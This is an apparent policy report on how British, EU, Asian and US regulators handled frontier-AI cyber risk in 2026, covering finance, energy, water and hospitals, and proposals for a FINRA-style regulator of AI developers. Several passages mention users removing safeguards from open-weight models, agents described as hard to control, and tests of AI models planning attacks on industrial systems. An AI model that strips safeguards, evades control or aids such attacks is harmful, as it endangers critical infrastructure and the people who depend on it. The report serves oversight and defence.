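In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises HM Treasury and the financial regulators, accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach in its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. The MPs wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specific to AI. They also wanted HM Treasury to place the major AI and cloud providers under direct oversight by the end of 2026, and could not see why it had been "so slow to use the new powers".

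The committee published the replies on 16 April. All three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). HM Treasury said existing rules required firms to manage the risks of their technology, and it expected to make its first decisions on suppliers in 2026. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed that stress tests were valuable and wrote that the Bank was adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, conceded that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", as Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reported.

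In her letter dated 1 April, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos, Breeden reported that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. That was probably correct, but within a week the urgent danger came from a model that most British banks did not have. The Bank had included changes in the outside cyber threat among its four AI concerns since April 2025. The MPs' main remedy, direct oversight of suppliers, would not have helped much, because it deals with services that banks buy.

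### How a supplier becomes a critical third party

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, began monitoring the system's dependence on outside suppliers in 2017. By 2021 it had concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud and other providers could make the system less stable unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament responded with the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which lets HM Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party". The regime came into force on 1 January 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*.

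The legal test is whether a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury considers how important the services are, and how many and what kinds of firms rely on them. The process usually begins with a recommendation from a regulator. If HM Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the supplier, and a three-month stage begins. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* puts the whole procedure at about six months.

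Once HM Treasury designates a supplier, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA oversee it jointly. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares the six fundamental rules for these suppliers to the broad principles that bind financial firms. The six rules require, among other things, integrity, prudence, effective risk management and openness with regulators. More detailed rules cover cyber resilience, the supplier's own supply chain, changes to its systems and incident handling. The regulators can demand information, commission an outside review, issue directions and, as a last resort, stop the supplier from serving financial firms.

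These powers do not make the supplier a regulated financial company. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that designation differs from authorisation, and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to British financial firms. Banks remain responsible for managing risks from their suppliers.

### Nine suppliers, none of them an AI laboratory

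HM Treasury designated its first four critical third parties in July 2026, eighteen months after the regime began. They were the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (*UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock, best known as an investment manager, also supplies other financial institutions with investment technology through its Aladdin platform.

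Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the nine. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the regulators oversee only the services on which the financial system depends. If a bank uses a frontier model through one of the designated cloud companies, and the model is part of an overseen service, the regulators can ask the cloud company how it would cope if the developer withdrew the model. They cannot question the developer in the same way, because it is not an overseen supplier.

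The Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations but noted that the government might later need to designate specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). Breeden had already confirmed that this was legally possible. The case for it became stronger in June, because a bank that had built an important process around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model while the US export controls lasted.

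On the other hand, a bank can often replace one AI model with another faster than it can move its records to a new cloud, and the law is meant for suppliers whose failure would hurt many firms at once. HM Treasury expects the total number of designations to remain small. Designating a developer as critical could let the regulators require it to keep its service to banks running and to report incidents, but would give them no general say over when it releases a model or how well its safeguards stop hackers.

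Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reported that on 24 November the regulators asked how they should recover the cost of overseeing these companies, with responses due by 19 January 2027. A regulator that can charge suppliers, which the American banking agencies cannot do, should find it easier to hire the specialists it needs, though it may also face more complaints from the companies about how much work those specialists do.

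### The Bank of England's findings on frontier models

British finance officials first responded to Mythos with public statements. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned in April that the model posed major cybersecurity risks, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 15 May the Bank, the FCA and HM Treasury warned in a joint statement published by the FCA that frontier models already had greater cyber abilities than a skilled practitioner, and worked faster and more cheaply. They told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, fix flaws faster, keep track of outside software and prepare to recover from attacks. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) notes that the statement created no new requirements but showed how the FCA expected firms to apply existing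 ones.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 7 July, gave the fullest analysis. The Bank saw a danger in the number of flaws that AI can find, even if nobody exploits them. Mozilla, for example, had reported fixing 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. A bank needs to test each software fix before it goes live, and rushing the tests may cause an outage. If many connected firms have to rush at once, the repairs alone could disrupt the financial system.

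The Bank said three things would decide whether attackers or defenders gained more: how much further the models improve, how soon criminals and hostile states get hold of them, and how quickly firms speed up their repairs. It then described three scenarios without assigning probabilities.

In the best scenario, defenders stay ahead and the backlog of unfixed flaws remains roughly stable, but firms face constant pressure to patch and may come to depend on a handful of AI developers for their defences. In the middle scenario, large firms protect themselves well, but an attack on a shared supplier, or on energy or telecoms, hits many of them at once. In the worst scenario, models improve quickly, attackers get them early and firms fall behind. Attackers could then exploit the same flaw at several institutions, and the disruption could spread to payments, trading and settlement.

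The Bank can influence only the speed of repairs. It cannot slow the development of models or stop a foreign company from publishing one. The Bank reported evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may trail the best closed models by only four to eight months, and that users can often remove their safeguards. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), put the lag at six to seven months. Measured from the announcement of Mythos, that lag would have given defenders until about October or November 2026.

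The Bank therefore put much of its effort into recovery. It is considering whether the most important systems should meet a higher standard, such as a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls a system from scratch in an isolated environment. Another option is a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service while the main system is down. These measures are a sensible choice when nobody can predict what the next model will do, because they would help against any method of attack. But they would be expensive, and the Bank acknowledged that smaller firms had fewer resources and less expertise to adapt.

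Two days later, Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, described three limits on attackers. The most advanced models struggled to work reliably and covertly in realistic conditions, they were costly to use at scale, and developers restricted access to the strongest. He warned against assuming that these limits would last. He supported some restriction of access but also wanted more international cooperation because the risks crossed borders. British authorities have little control over that access, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back in June.

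The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 called cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability than in July. It singled out the growing sophistication of AI agents and open-weight models, and cited recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control, individually or in groups.

### The EU's list of critical suppliers

The EU's counterpart to the British regime is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. The EU authorities for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets, rather than a finance ministry, jointly choose which suppliers to oversee. They start from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. Their criteria include how badly a large failure would affect financial services, how important the firms that rely on the supplier are,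 and how easily those firms could replace it. The supplier then has six weeks to respond before the authorities decide.

One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If the company withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, and the supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. But if it ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

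The authorities published their first list in November 2025, with 19 companies. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services among them. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* adds Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange. The list did not include Anthropic, OpenAI or the French developer Mistral. It still had 19 names in July 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

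Several companies are on both the British and the EU lists. In January 2026 the British regulators and the EU authorities signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing them. Bloomberg's European director asked in November for "a coherent global approach". Cooperation may spare companies from answering the same questions twice, and should help regulators most during an outage that affects both Britain and the EU.

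### Article 74 and the AI Office

Unlike Britain, the EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, which places stricter duties on AI systems used for purposes it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are mainly systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy (except those that detect fraud) and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance.

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the authority that already supervises a financial institution normally also enforces these duties when the institution uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services. A member state may choose another body if it ensures coordination. The enforcing authority can demand the system's documentation and training data, and it can demand the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. It must tell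 the European Central Bank, which supervises large euro-area banks, about any finding that matters for the safety of one of those banks.

Like Britain, the EU gave financial supervisors responsibility for AI in finance, but it attached legal duties. Article 74 has a narrow reach, because the credit and insurance categories do not cover agents that write a bank's software or defend its network. Those agents worried supervisors most in 2026, and supervisors have to deal with them mainly through DORA and ordinary banking law. The act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for credit and insurance systems.

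The AI Office, part of the Commission, is responsible for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. The US government had to use export law to do something similar with Fable 5.

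The division makes sense because a banking supervisor has no special insight into how a developer trains a model, and the AI Office has none into how a bank settles payments. It works less well when a risk involves both, as it would if a new model could break into banking software. The AI Office would then be responsible for the developer and the financial supervisors for the banks, and each would need information from the other within days. The law also does little about a model that its developer never offers in Europe but attackers elsewhere use against a European bank.

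The European Systemic Risk Board watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, much as the Bank of England's committee does for Britain's. It can issue warnings and recommendations but not orders. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report by the board's scientific advisers, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) wrote that reliance on a few AI suppliers and on similar models could make a financial crisis worse.

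### Powers in Japan, India and Singapore

The Asian laws and policies compared here predate Mythos, but they are relevant because they settle some questions that American law leaves open.

Japan's Banking Act allows the Financial Services Agency, the national supervisor, to demand reports from a company to which a bank has outsourced work, and to inspect it. The power extends to that company's subcontractors at every level, and they can refuse only on justifiable grounds. American examiners have no such clear authority. As in the United States, though, the power applies only if the bank has outsourced work, and it is debatable whether sending questions to an AI model counts. Japan's finance minister often also serves as minister for financial services, so one politician can speak for both the ministry and the supervisor, whereas in Washington Bessent needed Powell to be present for that.

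In 2023 the Reserve Bank of India directed banks that outsource technology work to include a contract clause recognising the central bank's authority to inspect the supplier and its subcontractors. A small bank on its own would have trouble getting a large technology company to accept such a clause. Because the rule applies to every bank, the company has to accept the clause or stop selling these services to Indian banks. American banks have no comparable rule to help them negotiate with AI developers.

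The Monetary Authority of Singapore is the country's central bank and supervises its whole financial sector. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The proposal expressly included generative AI and agents, which the American agencies left out five months later. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, judge how much harm each use could do, and apply controls from development to retirement. The proposal suggests that a supervisor can write something useful about generative AI and agents if it concentrates on how a firm manages AI and leaves the details of the technology open.

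### The G7 and the Financial Stability Board

The G7's main work on these risks is done by its Cyber Expert Group, which advises G7 finance ministers and central bank governors. The Bank of England and the US Treasury co-chair the group. In September 2025 it issued a statement on AI and cybersecurity, which set no rules. So the G7 was already treating the cyber risks of AI in finance as a subject for finance officials before Mythos, and the US Treasury already had a leading role. In July 2026 Bailey wrote that the group planned to speed up and greatly expand its work on AI.

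The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries. In June 2026 it proposed twelve sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. Bailey, who also chairs the board, said that one of them, on cyber risk, draws on early lessons from frontier models. At the end of August he warned G20 finance officials in a letter that frontier models could make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to scale, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026).

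Neither body can compel anyone, and their members supervise banks rather than developers. But national supervisors often build on the board's recommendations, so the twelve practices could influence what examiners ask in many countries. The practices may matter most where a supervisor has few AI specialists.

### Who led, and what it suggests about Washington

| | Who led the financial response | What brings a supplier under oversight | Who oversees frontier developers |
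|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Treasury, with the Federal Reserve | A contract to do covered work for a bank | No standing regulator; Commerce used export controls |
| Britain | Bank of England, FCA and HM Treasury jointly | Designation by HM Treasury | No regulator; the AI Security Institute tests models |
| European Union | Financial supervisors | Designation by the three EU financial authorities | AI Office |

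Britain had neither a minister like Bessent nor a depleted cyber agency, yet its finance officials acted within weeks of Mythos. Like the Canadian case, this suggests that exposure and existing contacts are enough to bring finance officials in early. However, the cases are not independent, because Bailey, Bessent and their staffs work together in the G7, and concern in one capital quickly spreads to the others.

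In 2026 HM Treasury, unlike the US Treasury, largely kept to its role as lead department for the financial sector's resilience. When Hillier's committee asked who was in charge, Bailey said that regulators, government and the security authorities shared responsibility. The National Cyber Security Centre supplied intelligence and technical advice, and the AI Security Institute, which belongs to the science department, tested models. HM Treasury did not run a clearinghouse for software flaws across the economy or help decide which models needed testing. Britain had working cyber and testing bodies, so it did not need its finance ministry for those jobs. This fits the explanation that the US Treasury moved beyond finance because of Bessent's standing and CISA's weakness. HM Treasury may also have had less to decide, because most of the leading developers are American.

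The comparison suggests that legal power does not explain why finance leads. HM Treasury has been able to designate suppliers since the start of 2025, which the US Treasury cannot do, but it first did so in July 2026, after MPs had complained about the delay. Its joint statement on frontier models in May relied on existing rules and the authority of the three bodies that signed it, much as Bessent had relied on a meeting.

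EU legislators divided the work in 2024, two years before Mythos, so the AI Office was already responsible for general-purpose models when the danger became urgent. The US Congress considered a licensing agency in 2023 but never created one, so in April 2026 whichever American official moved first could still take on the job.

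## 2026: energy regulators and sectors with weaker supervisors

No energy official is known to have competed with Bessent for that job, although the Department of Energy had a reasonable claim to it. The department coordinated the energy sector's security and had developed model tests under Biden's 2023 order. The power industry also had binding cybersecurity standards, which NERC writes and FERC approves. But in 2026, FERC and NERC's strongest new action on AI concerned data centres' electricity use. For defence against AI-enabled attacks, utilities got mostly advice and offers of help from AI developers.

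### Attacks on industrial controllers

On 19 August the NSA, the FBI and other federal agencies warned of an "active threat" to programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and switches. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that unidentified hackers were searching the internet for exposed Siemens controllers and using AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies urged operators to disconnect controllers from the internet and install patches, but the advisory did not require anyone to do so.

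Earlier in the summer, hackers with suspected links to Iran broke into dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the wider power supply. It is unclear how much AI contributed. On 17 August, the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS reported no evidence that the water attackers had used AI (*自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线*, 2026). The federal advisory two days later described AI-generated scripts for a type of controller involved in those attacks, but did not name the people behind them.

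In October the security company Frenos published tests of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Each model received information about a target and had to work out the steps to a set goal. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos tested only planning, did not name the models and earns its money from this kind of security work. But if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, as the Bank of England reported, anyone may be able to download a model as good as the top three by mid-2027.

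### What binds a utility that uses AI

FERC runs some cybersecurity audits besides those run by NERC's regional bodies. Its staff request data, visit sites, interview employees at several levels and watch equipment in operation, according to Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*. These audits are the closest thing to a bank examination in American energy regulation. But FERC audits only a handful of companies a year and checks them only against specific standards.

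In the year to September 2026, the auditors increasingly found AI tools inside the networks that the security standards cover, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. FERC's examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The utilities generally controlled the tools, though their methods varied. CIP-004-7, one of NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, requires a utility to authorise access to its important grid systems and to sensitive information about them, review that access and withdraw it when someone no longer needs it. FERC's staff applied these requirements to access that people gain through an AI tool. Their further suggestions were voluntary, and their report created no new standard.

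Access reviews work best when a tool changes little between reviews. Brager (2026), in *FERC's 2026 CIP Lessons Are an AI Change-Control Warning*, points out that a vendor can replace the model behind a product without anyone at the utility requesting a change. A new feature might let a tool that could only read data start issuing commands. Another standard, CIP-010, requires utilities to keep a baseline that includes installed software and open network ports, but according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a model update on the vendor's computers can leave that baseline untouched. Banks also have difficulty tracking changes that vendors make to their models.

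The auditors also found companies that had misjudged which rules applied to them. In two cases, a parent company or contractor controlled several companies' power plants from one centre. Each company had rated its own systems as low impact, although the plants together met the test for stricter rules. FERC did not connect this to AI, but an attacker who took over such a centre would control all the plants.

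State commissions regulate the local lines that the federal standards leave out. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited their "growing dependency" as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

The Department of Energy mainly supplied technology. Its Genesis Mission funds AI tools that help operators run the grid and speed up studies of new connections (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). In November officials described using AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on each other (Federal News Network, 2026, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*). In testimony on the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, Ball (2025) asked Congress to give the Energy Threat Analysis Center, which the department leads, a basis in law. Ball also asked for funding for programmes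 that help smaller utilities get intelligence, but neither request would have required utilities to do anything.

### Access to frontier models

Bessent had called the bank chiefs to the Treasury, but the best-documented meetings about AI and grid security in 2026 were with an AI developer. In July OpenAI hosted the security chiefs of a dozen large utilities in San Francisco. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026) reports that in September Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met executives from companies including Duke Energy, Exelon and NextEra. They discussed using Daybreak, OpenAI's $1 billion cybersecurity initiative, to strengthen the utilities' defences. Altman was promoting his own company's product, weeks after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

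Anthropic acted less directly, through companies that already protect infrastructure, such as Dragos, CrowdStrike and Rockwell Automation. In October it began providing them with frontier models, engineers and threat research to use on their customers' systems. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure*, found it unclear who would pay for the computing and how the companies would test repairs without disrupting a utility. Patching power-industry software has often taken months of coordination with vendors, according to POWER Magazine, though AI may shorten that by writing some of the patches.

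A large bank can decide by itself to spend more on security, but a regulated utility usually needs its state commission's approval to recover the cost from customers. OpenAI's head of energy policy told Mak that this limits what utilities can spend on technology. A commission with no cybersecurity specialists can therefore strongly influence whether a utility can afford AI defences.

### One standard, from first request to enforcement

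NERC's standards can take years to come into force, as CIP-015 shows. It requires utilities to monitor traffic inside their most important control networks to spot intruders who have already got past the outer defences. FERC ordered NERC to write the standard in January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. NERC filed it in June 2024, and FERC approved it a year later. The first compliance deadline, for utilities' control centres, is 1 October 2028.

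In August 2026 FERC approved a wider version of the standard, which adds the systems that control electronic and physical access. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* reports that the additions apply at control centres from October 2029, and that other sites of medium importance must start monitoring in October 2030 and meet the full standard a year later. The first enforceable duty comes five years and eight months after FERC's earlier order, and the last more than eight and a half years after it.

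Anthropic released Mythos 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. At that rate, one developer could release more than 30 models between FERC's order and the first compliance date.

The standard is better than this comparison suggests, because monitoring a network helps against any intruder, whether or not they use AI. A standard written around the models of 2023 would already be useless. Faster drafting would also shorten only part of the delay. Drafting and FERC's review took 29 months, but utilities then got another 39 to buy the equipment and install it on networks they cannot simply switch off. The delay does more harm when a new model makes a specific protection urgent. If FERC had ordered a standard the day after Anthropic announced Mythos and NERC had kept to the same timetable, utilities would not have had to comply until about the end of 2031.

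### Alerts and emergency orders

NERC can act faster by sending an alert. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* describes three levels. Level 1 alerts provide information and require no response. Level 2 alerts recommend actions, and companies must respond. Level 3 alerts, the highest level and rarely used, set out "essential actions" and also require a response. An alert can require a company to report what it has done, but it is not a reliability standard, so ignoring the recommended action does not by itself violate one.

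In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert about data centres. It required grid operators and planners to assess their modelling, protection and communications for large computing facilities, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Their answers were due by 3 August, The Electricity Forum's *NERC Level 3 Alert Raises Urgency on Data Centers* reported, so NERC had information from across the industry within about three months. NERC has also used alerts for security. MRO's *Recommendation To Industry on NERC Level 2 Alert* describes one about remote access from other countries to grid equipment. NERC does not appear to have published a comparable alert on AI-enabled attacks, though it can keep sensitive alerts confidential.

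The energy secretary's orders in a declared grid security emergency are stronger, because utilities must obey them. An older power lets the secretary order plants to generate and networks to connect during a shortage. These powers help keep electricity flowing during an attack, but Congress did not design them to make utilities strengthen their networks beforehand or to make a developer withdraw a model.

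### Data centres as customers

NERC drew up its May alert after data centres in Virginia and Texas abruptly went offline, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. When a very large customer suddenly stops drawing power, operators have to rebalance the grid within seconds. A hacker could cause the same problem by switching off several data centres at once.

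FERC's first step, on 18 June, was to order all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or rewrite their terms for connecting large customers (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators*). The Trump administration had wanted more, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them, and called this "a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). The orders affect AI companies only through the operators' terms.

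On 16 July FERC went further and directed NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other computing facilities, according to Patel's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). FERC can do this because the law covers users of the bulk-power system as well as its owners and operators. By 15 October the drafts were awaiting approval from NERC's board and federal regulators, Utility Dive reported in *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (2026). They would apply to computing facilities that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC had started work on the subject before FERC's order, but it still moved much faster than it had on network monitoring.

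If FERC approves the standards, a company that runs a large AI data centre could face audits and fines. That company may be an AI developer, a cloud provider or a specialist data-centre firm. The authority covers only how the data centre uses electricity, so an auditor could ask why it disconnected from the grid but not whether a model trained there can hack a substation.

### Drinking water

The United States has about 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized water systems, which serve most of the population, and about 45,000 small ones that each serve 3,300 people or fewer. About 80% of systems lack basic cybersecurity, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can require systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and prepare emergency plans. These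 systems certify to the EPA that they have done so but do not have to send it the assessment. In an emergency, the EPA can order a system to fix a critical flaw.

In March 2023 the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to existing inspections. State inspectors visit water systems every few years for a "sanitary survey" of their water sources, treatment, pumps and management. The agency issued a memo interpreting the survey to include the computers that run the equipment, which would have required states to check them. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, with support from water industry associations, arguing that the EPA was creating new duties without authority or proper procedure. A federal appeals court suspended the memo in July, and the agency withdrew it in October, before any court had decided the case.

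The objectors had a practical point, because an inspector trained in water treatment may know little about network security and small towns had no money for repairs. But no measure of similar scope replaced the memo. During the 2026 attacks, some towns lost control of water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The White House and Texas then began a pilot in which security companies find and address weaknesses in water systems for free. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff proposed binding standards scaled to a system's size, with $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. Kramer and colleagues considered the administration's efforts well intentioned but too limited to address the underlying causes.

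### Hospitals

Hospitals have a binding federal security rule, but it covers patient data. The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act requires them to keep electronic health records confidential, accurate and available. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, enforces it, usually after a breach or a complaint. In November 2024 the department's inspector general found that the office had checked only 8 of 180 requirements in its audits, none of them about technical safeguards. At the start of 2025 the department proposed a much stricter rule that would require encryption and multi-factor login, and hospital groups objected to its cost.

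Other inspectors visit hospitals for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. They check each hospital's quality of care and emergency plans, but testing its networks is not part of their job. June's executive order offered help to rural hospitals but gave nobody new power to inspect them.

Health law extends further than banking law in that a company handling patient data for a hospital must itself follow the Security Rule, as must its subcontractors. An AI developer that processes patient records for a hospital therefore answers directly to the Office for Civil Rights, even if the hospital uses the model through another supplier. The office can ask how the developer protects the records, but the rule gives it no authority over whether the model can help someone attack another hospital.

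### Who would come after an attack

If an attacker used an AI agent to enter an organisation's network and shut down its equipment, the type of organisation would determine which inspectors could investigate and what they could demand.

| | Electricity | Drinking water | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal legal power | Binding standards for the bulk-power system | Risk assessments, emergency plans and emergency orders | Protection of electronic patient data |
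| Inspectors | NERC's regional auditors and FERC staff | State inspectors, with no federal duty to check cybersecurity | Civil rights office for data; Medicare inspectors for care |
| Cyber rules | Detailed, with large daily fines | No general federal minimum | A general rule on patient data |
| Examiner to call after an attack | Yes, except on local lines in many states | Usually none with cyber powers | An investigator, if patient data is involved |

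At a transmission company, auditors could demand records, interview control-room staff and seek penalties if the company had broken a standard. The company might also have to file separate reports with several federal agencies, each with its own deadline, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes. At a small water system, the FBI and CISA might offer to help, but neither is a regulator that could later require repairs. A hospital would probably deal with the civil rights office, because ransomware usually affects patient records, but that office might have no case if the attack stopped only the heating or the lifts.

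### Is finance unusual?

The electricity sector partly supports the idea that responsibility for AI risk moves to bodies with existing powers. FERC's auditors were already checking who had access to grid systems, so they could ask about ChatGPT without a new law, as bank examiners did. But these powers did not put energy officials in charge of AI risk beyond their sector, even though the Department of Energy had closer links to technical experts than the Treasury did.

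The EPA's failure is stronger evidence, because the agency tried to do what bank examiners do routinely: add questions about a new technology to an existing inspection. Bank examiners can do this because the law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs. The EPA had to argue that a survey of pumps and pipes included computers, and that argument lasted only months in court. An existing regulator can therefore take on AI risk fairly easily if it has broad inspection powers and its staff already make visits, but few American regulators outside finance have both. This makes finance closer to an exception than a model for other sectors, with electricity somewhere between finance and the rest.

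Energy regulators may still gain more direct authority over some AI companies than bank examiners have. Under the draft data-centre standards, NERC could audit and fine an AI developer that runs its own large data centre, even if it sells nothing to utilities.

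## July to December 2026: proposals for a financial-style regulator of AI developers

By July 2026 the US government had twice held back frontier models without a settled procedure, first through export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and then through its request to OpenAI over Sol. Both developers thought officials had gone too far. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all asking for a permanent system, and Treasury Secretary Bessent was helping to develop one. His plan, like several others that year, was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

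### How FINRA works

FINRA, like NERC in electricity, is a self-regulatory organisation. It is a private, nonprofit company that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the stock and bond markets. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA before it can trade securities, and it has no rival body to join (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

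Twelve of the 22 governors on FINRA's board are public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. The other ten come from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The SEC requires the board to have an independent majority.

FINRA's rules cover how firms treat customers, supervise staff, keep records and guard against fraud and money laundering. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them, a power that FERC lacks over NERC's electricity standards.

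FINRA's own staff examine the firms. If they find a firm selling risky investments to retired people who cannot afford the losses, FINRA can fine it, make it repay the customers, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Expulsion usually ends the business, because a firm outside FINRA cannot trade.

### Three proposals for AI

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a similar body for frontier AI in April. Thomas argued that competition gives developers a reason to cut corners on testing, even if all of them would prefer better tests, because a developer that spends longer testing a model releases it later and loses customers to rivals. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety commitment on new models, explaining that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Compulsory membership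 would put the same burden on every developer. An act of Congress could also protect rivals from antitrust law when they agreed on safety standards.

Under this plan Congress would create a new supervising agency, drawing on the experts at CAISI, the Department of Commerce's testing centre. Developers above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending would have to join the private body. Thomas wanted that body to be the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that every major developer except xAI had already joined. If a model scored above a set level on a test of its ability to help make biological weapons, its developer would have to submit further test results before release. The body could block the release if the results were inadequate. If the developer went ahead anyway, the body could suspend the model and impose a fine.

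Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a gentler start on 14 July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggested that developers at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. This would apply to American and foreign models, open or closed, but only to those above a threshold that the new body would set and regularly update. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis wanted it operating "before year-end" and called his talks with the administration very positive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

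Three days later Bloomberg reported on the plan that Bessent had helped develop. The plan would create an independent agency for AI that reported to the SEC, according to the version of the article in Claims Journal. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's anonymous sources described the plan as an attempt to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks and developers tired of inconsistent treatment. Both industries would help set the safety standards, a role that neither Thomas nor Hassabis had proposed for banks.

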